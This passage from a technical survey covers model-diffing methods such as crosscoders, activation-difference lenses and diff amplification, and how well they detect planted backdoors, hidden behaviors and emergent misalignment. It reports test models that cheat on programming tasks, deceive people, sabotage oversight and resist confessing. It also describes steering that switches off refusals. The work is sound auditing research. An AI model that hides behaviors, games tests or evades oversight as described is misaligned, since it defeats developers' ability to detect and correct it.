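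loss = ‖a_P − â_P‖² + ‖a_S − â_S‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖sⱼ‖)

The L1 penalty pushes most activities to zero, and λ sets its strength. It multiplies each activity by the lengths of the decoder directions because training could otherwise lower the penalty without setting more activities to zero, by halving every activity and doubling every direction.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) explains that version-specific latents arise because the penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions separately. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the successor and 0.1 in the predecessor. The sum is 1.1, so removing the predecessor's direction reduces it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, removing the predecessor's direction would reduce it by only 0.005. Adding the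 lengths separately therefore pushes small directions to zero much more strongly.

### Sorting latents by the length of their directions

A latent that helps to reconstruct only one version needs no direction in the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with a relative norm:

r = ½ [1 + (‖s‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖s‖, ‖p‖)]

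The value is 0 if only the predecessor has a direction, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if only the successor has one. They count latents between 0 and 0.1 as predecessor-only, between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and between 0.9 and 1 as successor-only. Four invented latents show how the sorting works:

| Latent | Length in predecessor | Length in successor | r | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
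| A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | Shared |
| B | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.975 | Successor-only |
| C | 1.20 | 0.06 | 0.025 | Predecessor-only |
| D | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | None |

Some papers use ‖s‖ / (‖p‖ + ‖s‖) instead. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but differ in between. For example, latent D would score 0.71 with this formula.

Unlike CKA, this sorting is sensitive to the overall size of the activations. If the successor's activations were all 1.5 times as large but otherwise unchanged, a latent's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, and it would no longer be classed as shared. Minder and colleagues saw a milder shift of this kind in a chat model. Rescaling both models' activations to the same typical size before training the crosscoder prevents this shift.

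When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it, the latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Of a million latents, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, together about 1% of the total.

Shared latents can also reveal changes, because a latent's direction in one model may differ from its direction in the other. The two directions agreed closely for almost all shared latents, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these latents' concepts in a new way. In later comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such latents often respond to a single token in a specific context. A reviewer who read only the list of successor-only latents would miss them. Comparing directions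 works only when the successor is a fine-tuned version of the earlier model, because the units of separately trained models do not correspond.

### Why version-specific latents are often hard to read

Most of the version-specific latents in Lindsey and colleagues' trial were hard to interpret, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why. In their comparisons, version-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts.

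They reproduced the pattern with artificial activations built from known concepts. Version-specific latents fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both, so its net benefit is about twice as large. When dictionary space is short, a version-specific latent therefore has to cover several concepts to be worth including. Space is always short in practice, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries cover far less than everything a large model represents.

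To keep version-specific latents from mixing several concepts, researchers reserved about 10,000 of a crosscoder's 250,000 latents for shared concepts. Each reserved latent had the same direction in both models and received only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so these latents could represent much of what the models had in common. When the researchers then compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, most of the version-specific latents represented a single concept, usually related to tool use or chatbot behavior.

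### Two ways a shared concept can look new

Even a latent with a clear meaning may be in the wrong group. Minder and colleagues found two artifacts of the L1 penalty that make a concept present in both models look specific to one.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose that a concept contributes 1 to the successor's activations and 0.3 to the predecessor's, and that λ is 0.8. For a true contribution t, training chooses the reconstruction c that minimizes

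(t − c)² + λc

The solution is c = t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 0.6 in the successor and nothing in the predecessor. The latent gets a relative norm of exactly 1, even though the predecessor represents the concept at 30% of the successor's strength. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the predecessor's reconstruction error.

In the other artifact, "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a predecessor-only latent and a successor-only one. Leaving out λ, a shared latent with an activity of 2 and directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate latents with the same activity have a total penalty of 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, so training does not favor the correct description, the shared latent.

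An L1 crosscoder is especially likely to split a shared concept into two model-specific latents when the models use the concept on partly different texts. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one for the texts where both models use the concept and one for each model's remaining texts, but the L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of predecessor-only and successor-only latents with nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active on different texts, so the models seemed to encode the same concept but use it in different contexts.

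This may also help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of latents specific to each model, which seems odd if fine-tuning mostly adds features. They reproduced the symmetry by simulating concepts that both models had but often used at different times.

To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed "latent scaling". It takes a latent that looks successor-only and tests whether its direction helps to explain the predecessor's activations after all. The researcher finds the multiplier β_P that minimizes

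Σ ‖β_P fⱼsⱼ − a_P‖²

over many tokens, then finds β_S in the same way for the successor's activations. The ratio ν = β_P / β_S is near 0 for a concept that only the successor has, and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. It is 0.3 in the shrinkage example and 1 in the decoupling example.

Two further ratios identify the cause. The error ratio uses the part of each model's activations that the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A high value points to shrinkage, because the lost concept is still in the error. The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructed activations, and a high value points to decoupling, because another latent has already rebuilt the concept. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the successor if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

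### Limiting the number of active latents

BatchTopK, a different way to enforce sparsity, largely removes both artifacts. For each batch of n tokens, it multiplies every latent's activity on every token by the summed lengths of the latent's two directions. It keeps the n × k highest values and sets the rest to zero, so an average of k latents stay active per token. Because it has no penalty on size, it removes the pressure to shrink a small direction in the predecessor to zero. Splitting a shared concept uses two of the n × k places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

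Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table shows how many latents had a relative norm of at least 0.9 and what share of those counted as false because their ν exceeded 0.6.

| Predecessor and successor | L1: successor-only | False | BatchTopK: successor-only | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
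| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The 134 BatchTopK latents for Gemma were highly interpretable. Several related to refusal but had different triggers. One responded to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded strongly to a hostile remark about a nationality but not at all to a question about building a bomb. A third was more than three times as active when a user asked about times the model had been scared as when the user asked about times people are scared.

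The models in the last two rows did differ, despite the zeros. Latent scaling found 13 BatchTopK latents strongly specific to the medical model, with ratios below 0.2, but none reached the relative-norm cutoff. An empty successor-only list is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing, particularly when the fine-tuning was narrow.

BatchTopK also favors shared latents, because it ranks latents by their total benefit across both models. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, ranks above a version-specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues ranked the latents separately for each model, they got more successor-only latents but also more decoupling, and no net gain in genuine successor-only latents.

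Developers can keep an existing L1 crosscoder and rank its latents by latent scaling instead of relative norm. Latents identified this way affected the model's output nearly as much as the best BatchTopK latents, at least over the first few tokens of a response.

### Comparing different architectures

The preference for shared latents becomes a bigger problem when the successor has a new architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and examined the 500 latents most specific to each model. Even these latents had decoder directions in both models. On average, the direction in the other model was about an eighth as long as the direction in the latent's own model for the Llama latents, and about a fifth as long for the Qwen latents.

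Their dedicated-feature crosscoder fixes the groups before training. In one version, 5% of the 131,072 latents can reconstruct only the first model, 5% only the second, and the remaining 90% both. The loss becomes

‖a_A − â_A(A-only and shared latents)‖² + ‖a_B − â_B(B-only and shared latents)‖²

plus a small term that revives unused latents. A latent reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so B's reconstruction error cannot push it toward a shared concept.

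The two models also split text into tokens differently. For instance, one may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The method extends the shorter piece of text until the two match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. It aligned over 99% of 1,000 sample texts, and most of the failures were chats with unusual characters such as emoji or curly quotation marks.

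On artificial data, the dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, but usually with more false positives. To test exclusivity in Llama and Qwen without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then added the original direction to one model's activations and the translated direction to the other's, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. The dedicated latents more often had effects that did not carry over to the other model.

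The Qwen model had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and the Llama model had one for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a latent that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. The researchers had not known to look for this latent. Strengthening it made the model refuse on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

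Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and then running separate tests. They also caution that an exclusive latent does not imply an exclusive concept. Llama may well represent the Party's positions, but without a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Retraining the crosscoder can also change which exclusive latents appear. In five runs with different random seeds or shares of reserved latents, the broad latent for Party alignment appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four.

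The researcher decides how many latents to reserve for each model, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ. Even two identical models would each have 5% of the latents reserved for them. In early trials on base and fine-tuned versions of one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found that this method produced "mirror features", similar latents in both reserved sets. The method therefore suits a successor with a new architecture better than a fine-tuned one.

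### Finding small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning can change behavior considerably while barely changing the activations. If it shifts the activations by a tenth of their length on one token in a hundred, the shift accounts for 1% of the squared length on those tokens and 0.01% overall. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma left about 12% of the variance unexplained, so a crosscoder of that quality could omit the shift with almost no increase in reconstruction error. This error depends mostly on strong directions, much as CKA does.

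Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations, Δ = a_S − a_P. Whatever the models have in common cancels out, so a small shift can make up most of what remains. The extra loss is

‖Δ − Σⱼ fⱼ(sⱼ − pⱼ)‖², summed over the non-shared latents only

One crosscoder design sets aside 20% of the latents as shared and leaves them out of the sum, so that they cannot absorb the difference. The remaining 80% have a smaller budget of active latents.

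The choice of text also helps. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the predecessor answer half and the successor the other half, then ran both models on all the prompts and answers. The successor's answers are likely to show traces of what fine-tuning changed, even if nobody knows which prompts to choose. By default, the team also included the fine-tuning data where it was available, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

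A method designed to find small differences might report some that don't exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent stood out. Such a comparison is a useful baseline for a real version pair, as shuffled inputs are for a similarity score. The method also found relevant latents in all ten models with planted changes, though these changes may be easier to detect than those in real releases.

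### What a crosscoder leaves out

A crosscoder describes only the part of the activations it can reconstruct. Minder and colleagues measured how much the rest affects behavior. They started with the base model's activations, added the differences the crosscoder had captured, and fed the result into the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence to compare the resulting token predictions with those of the real chat model. Adding the captured differences closed 59% of the gap between using the base model's activations and using the chat model's own.

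Adding only the differences that the crosscoder had failed to capture closed slightly more of the gap to the chat model's behavior than adding the whole dictionary did. The unexplained remainder thus held at least as much information about that behavior as the dictionary. Over the first nine tokens of the response, however, the dictionary closed 78% of the gap and the remainder closed much less. A crosscoder may therefore be better at showing how a model begins its answer, including whether it refuses, than what it does over a long response.

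A crosscoder also cannot form a latent for a concept that never appears in its training text, so it can miss backdoor triggers and other rare inputs. Even the text's formatting can matter. About 40% of Minder and colleagues' successor-only latents for Gemma were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. In a crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models, using text without these markers, they found that only 1.6% of latents were successor-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. The other crosscoder also had a smaller dictionary, which may account for some of the difference.

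Crosscoders are also poorly suited to detecting changes in how a model uses its existing concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not distinguish a new concept from an old one that had become active in different situations. Kassem and colleagues' results suggest that emergent misalignment involves an old concept becoming active in this way. When they added the direction of the main latent they found to the original model's activations, that model also gave misaligned answers. The original model could evidently already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning had made the model use it. For a safety reviewer, a harmful concept that the successor has started to use may matter as much as one it has newly learned.

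A change can also lie in the computation between layers, while a crosscoder trained on one layer sees only the results up to that point. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the computation directly. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that processes each token's activations separately. They run the predecessor's MLP and add a sparse dictionary T that learns what fine-tuning changed:

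successor's MLP(x) ≈ predecessor's MLP(x) + T(x)

Every latent in T is part of the difference by construction, so researchers don't need to sort latents by length afterwards. Hu and colleagues applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a version trained to reason at length. Only about 9% of the latents related directly to behaviors distinctive of reasoning models. Another 48% resembled latents from an ordinary language model, such as ones for punctuation, and 37% concerned technical content.

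About 5,600 latents, or 2.5% of the total, accounted for the model's tendency to write words like "wait" and reconsider. Removing them from the adapter cut response length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The method uses the successor's attention layers, which move information between tokens, as they are, so it cannot explain changes in those layers. It also cannot always distinguish a new computation from an old one whose output has been rotated or rescaled.

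### A list of latents compared with a similarity score

A crosscoder's list might include a new latent for refusing requests based on stereotypes. A reviewer can read the texts that activate this latent, strengthen or suppress it, and write behavioral tests for whatever it seems to control. A similarity score doesn't identify features to investigate, but it covers all the recorded activations, including any part that a crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

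The number of version-specific latents cannot replace a score for how much two models differ overall. For the same pair of Gemma base and chat models, one sparsity rule gave 3,176 such latents and the other gave 134. The number also depends on the dictionary size, the cutoffs and the training text. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore present their method as a way to discover particular differences, not to measure the overall difference.

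The list also takes far more computation to produce than a CKA score, which requires a few matrix products on a table of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about a day collecting activations on three high-end graphics processors and another day training each crosscoder on a single processor. Interpreting the latents took roughly 500,000 queries to a large language model per experiment.

Crosscoder results from successive releases are also harder to combine than Procrustes distances. Separate crosscoders learn separate dictionaries, so a latent in one may have no counterpart in the next. Lindsey and colleagues note that a single crosscoder can cover more than two models, which would give several releases a common list of latents. But *SharedSAE* points out that crosscoders do not fit a new model to a fixed dictionary, so the developer would have to retrain the crosscoder for each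 new release.

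## How reliably model diffing finds a changed behavior

To rely on a diff, a developer needs to know how often it misses a real change in behavior and how often it reports one that isn't there. Researchers usually estimate these error rates on models they have deliberately trained to behave differently, so they know which change the diff should find.

### Crosscoders on ten planted changes

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder, which also learns to predict the difference between two models' activations, on ten fine-tuned models. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about a Kansas abortion vote and the other about baking cakes. Six were Llama and Qwen models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. One played a guessing game in which it hinted at the word "gold" without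 saying it. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences with no visible connection to them, an effect called subliminal learning.

For each model, the researchers took the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned version and steered with them, adding or subtracting a latent's direction while the model wrote. They counted a detection if steering changed the behavior as expected and the texts that most activated the latent fitted the planted change. For example, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers added the cake latent's direction.

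The table compares Delta-Crosscoder with a crosscoder that reserves some latents for shared concepts and with an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder that keeps 400 latents active per token.

| Planted change | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Reserved shared latents | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
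| Guessing game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

With 200 active latents, BatchTopK found four or five of the changes (the paper gives both figures). Kassem and colleagues call the 40% and 60% failure rates "false positives", but these are miss rates. The best evidence on false positives is their comparison of two identical models, in which no latent stood out. In most of the fine-tuned models, though, only the top-ranked of the three latents affected behavior, so a reviewer would spend some time on latents that don't affect it.

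The standard for success was also fairly lenient. In the cat-loving model, steering with the latent had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. It changed answers to direct questions about favorite animals, but in the original model it produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and a reviewer who didn't might have dismissed the latent.

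### Differences between models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, and GPT-OSS with a DeepSeek model, without a planted behavior to check their findings against. They relied on steering to test whether a latent caused the behavior it seemed to represent. For the main political latents in Qwen and Llama, they varied the steering strength across 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers for ideology and coherence.

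Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Strengthening its latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party made it produce propaganda, while suppressing the latent produced a more truthful answer. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. Strengthening Llama's latent for American exceptionalism made it assert American superiority but left Qwen's ratings unchanged. Even when the prompts concerned other countries, the steered models brought up China or the United States, so the latents did not simply represent propaganda or national pride.

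Strengthening a latent shows that it can produce a behavior. Suppressing it is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it, and suppressing the American latent had no clear effect. Suppressing GPT-OSS's copyright latent, however, led the model to answer requests for copyrighted text that it would normally refuse, although it mostly made the text up. The DeepSeek model also had a latent for alignment with the Party, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not independent confirmation.

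The method also missed some differences in these comparisons. Separate latents for the Party's positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in only some training runs, and an ordinary crosscoder found only one broad latent for Party alignment. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, but not the copyright latent. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the project, adds that the researchers had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

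### Reading the average difference

A much simpler method does about as well as Delta-Crosscoder on most planted changes. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract one model's activations from the other's for each of the first five tokens, and average the difference at each position over the texts.
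3. Convert each average into a list of related words, for example by passing it through the model's output layer.
4. Add the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read what it writes.

The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet for a model trained on false baking facts the word lists included "culinary".

The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. The first agent received high grades for identifying specific details on 30% of models, and the second on 1%.

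Kassem and colleagues found that Delta-Crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens scored about equally on misalignment, false facts and the guessing game, while the lens did better on subliminal learning. The comparison was uneven because Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only a fixed set of results, while the lens's agent could question the models. But Delta-Crosscoder needs about 200 million tokens of training data, and the lens needs no training.

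Output scores alone can also reveal what fine-tuning changed. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on ordinary web text and, at each position, list the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. They then rank tokens by the number of lists each appears on. This method produced more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens, including when they diluted the fine-tuning data with unrelated text. They did not compare it directly with crosscoders.

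A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, which had been further trained to hide them. One pass of Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" for the belief that reward models favor recipes containing it. Using Spanish or multilingual text produced color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. The miss rate therefore depended on the text, and it may have been as high as two thirds in a single pass. Matching words to beliefs is also easier for someone who already has the list of beliefs. Without it, a reviewer who saw "aluminum" near the top of the results would probably not guess that the model had learned to add atomic numbers to its answers.

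### Comparing what the models write

Developers can also look for differences without access to activations or output scores. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described how each pair of responses differed, grouped the descriptions and summarized each group. In the other, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder processed the responses to identify features that were more common in one model's writing. They tested the claims from both methods on 500 new prompts and found them about equally accurate. Neither method uses a crosscoder, so the study doesn't show whether language-model summaries can match one.

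Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice more often. This claim correctly identified the model whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. Only the summaries included the drop in average response length from 496 tokens to 68. The methods also worked on naturally occurring versions of a model, finding that a preview release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable release. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of preview responses and 0.7% of stable ones.

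Google DeepMind's interpretability team built diffing agents that choose their own prompts to compare two models. Over up to ten rounds, an agent questions both models, forms a hypothesis and tries to confirm it. The team instructs it to assume the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise. The team reports a low rate of false positives when the models were identical.

To test the agents against known answers, the team gave one copy of a model hidden instructions that applied only to certain prompts, such as avoiding the letter "e" when the prompt contained quotation marks. The agents were better at identifying the changed behavior than the condition that triggered it. With subtler changes, they almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only one model. They also found differences between released models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added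 suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm.

Kempf and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team both tested a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both missed this planted behavior and instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later checked their data and found that the assumption never appeared explicitly in the model's responses. The Google DeepMind team attributes its failure to the test model, whose side effects were easier to notice than the intended behavior. But a real successor will also differ from its predecessor in many harmless ways, which could distract from a more serious change.

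### False positives that only a control reveals

Testing a method on two identical models is a weak check on false positives, because real versions of a model always differ. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used a stricter check in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. For every model with a backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method reports the same thing for both models, it has detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

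Two apparent successes failed when checked against controls. One method ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens for some of the backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the controls. In another case, refusal-related words seemed to reveal a backdoor, but the control showed that they did not. The strongest method, which compares the two models' weights, ranked a word describing the hidden behavior in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, this scoring requires knowing the word in advance, and every method tested failed in some cases.

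The same problem can affect a comparison of two releases. If the successor was trained on more medical text, a diff may list medical words whether or not the model's medical advice has become worse. A control model trained on the same topics with known good answers would help distinguish the effect of worse advice from that of more medical training text.

### Whether a latent shifts before the behavior appears

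Looking inside a model would be most useful if it revealed a change before tests could detect it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report evidence of this from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested the effect of steering with the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. A "toxic persona" latent, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect on misalignment. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

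The researchers then trained models on different mixtures of good and bad data. The misalignment score rose above zero only when the bad share reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. But the toxic persona latent was already noticeably more active at 5%. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test. In other tests, this model deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

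This is the clearest case of a latent revealing a problem that a standard test missed. It is weaker evidence of an early warning, because each mixture produced a separate model, and the latent's activation rose at a lower share of bad data rather than earlier in one model's training. The latent may also have tracked a behavior that was already present but too rare to show up on the 44 test prompts, where the score was zero. With the same 5% share of bad data, a much smaller Llama model gave harmful answers about once in 10,000 attempts in the diff amplification experiments described below. Detecting such a rare behavior would be just as useful to a reviewer as an early warning.

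*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with just one of these latents could make it give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

Finding such a latent is harder when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues chose theirs using prompts already known to elicit misalignment. When they used only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent was still among the 100 with the largest increases, so someone reviewing all 100 could have noticed it. They describe their case as relatively easy because the misbehavior was known and prominent, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

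Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most aren't necessarily the ones that cause the behavior. They estimate each latent's effect on the probability of a bad answer, which identified more of the latents that control misalignment than ranking by change in activity did. They expect ranking by change to do even worse after broader fine-tuning. But their method needs examples of the bad answers, so it can only explain problems that are already known.

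### Making rare behavior more common

Diff amplification exaggerates the change between two models until rare effects become frequent enough to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) applies this formula to the scores for every possible next token:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

A larger α exaggerates the change more. Suppose a model has only two possible responses, and training raises the odds of the harmful one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, amplification multiplies the odds by another factor of 100, to 1 in 10. If training does not change the odds, amplification has no effect.

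Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common in Llama models fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, the rate of harmful answers to one unrelated question rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.

Another experiment tested for early warning within a single training run. A small language model, OLMo 2, always refused one harmful request before a stage of reinforcement learning, but complied about 1 time in 100 afterwards. When only 5% of that stage was complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, while the amplified model complied 1 time in 25. The difference between two checkpoints therefore predicted the behavior before it appeared in ordinary samples. However, the experiment covered only one prompt, and the difference was in the output scores, not the activations.

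In a model with a backdoor, amplification raised the rate of the hidden response without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. This worked because the backdoor leaked slightly into ordinary responses. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would not leak.

Amplified rates are inflated by design, so they can't be used as estimates of how often the successor misbehaves. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses amplification as a first step toward such estimates. It cautions that the same α produces shifts of different sizes in different fine-tuned models, so a developer can't rank releases by their amplified rates at a fixed α.

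### When the diff shows nothing worrying

A diff that finds no worrying difference would be the most useful result for arguing that conclusions about an old version also apply to a new one. The lower the method's miss rate, the stronger this evidence is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version has a serious new problem, and the method never gives false positives. If the method misses 5% of such problems, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it misses two thirds, the chance falls only to 6.9%.

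Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in all ten of its tests, but ten tests are too few to establish a low miss rate, even for planted changes. A method that misses 26% of planted changes would still find ten out of ten about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% would take 59 tests without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299. These figures assume independent tests, but six of the ten models were variations on emergent misalignment.

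More tests of this kind would not establish how reliably model diffing finds a changed behavior, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing baking, regardless of the input. To test this, they computed the average difference between the two models' activations, then replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the constant signal were useful only for the narrow data.

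The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed in unrelated text, even at one part to ten. With equal amounts of each, none of their agents reliably identified even the broad subject. In one model, the added text also weakened the planted belief, leaving less to find, but this effect was much smaller in the other two. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace, and most new releases result from this broader kind of training.

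Making a test model more realistic does not always make its changed behavior harder to find. Diff Mining still worked when two thirds of the training data was unrelated text. *How to train your model organism* (2026) retrained a test model to make it more capable and natural, and converting its activations into words then became more informative. An automated system using those words recovered the model's hidden rule with an accuracy of 0.76, up from 0.56. These results are evidence that less crude changes can also be detected, but the changes tested were still planted.

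How researchers plant a behavior can matter as much as the method used to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, some on documents describing the behavior and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then had an AI agent investigate each model. Among models given one type of training against confessing, tools for examining activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behavior came from documents, but success stayed at about 34% when it came from demonstrations.

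*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar pattern when it compared these models' weights with the originals'. The comparison helped substantially with models trained on documents but hardly at all with those trained on demonstrations. A miss rate measured on one type of planted change therefore may not apply to another type, let alone to an unintended change.

A reviewer can also overlook evidence that the tool has found. Jiralerspong and Bricken used automated descriptions to pick potentially concerning latents from a much longer list, so a misleading description could have caused them to miss an important latent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to improve an agent's results. The agent sometimes underused a tool, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into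 a correct hypothesis. A miss rate should therefore be measured over the whole process, including the step where a person or agent decides which differences are worrying.

Behavioral tests may not catch what a diff misses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tried ten ways of drawing out hidden behaviors and collected 100 responses per model for each. The models with hidden behaviors showed signs of them no more often than the controls did. If a diff and a set of behavioral tests both find nothing, they may have missed the same behavior.

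Researchers could get better evidence by planting behaviors in models during full-scale post-training, without telling reviewers which models have them. The behaviors should vary in how rare they are and how the models learned them, and matched control models should get the same training minus the planted behavior. Researchers could then report separate miss rates for common and rare behaviors.

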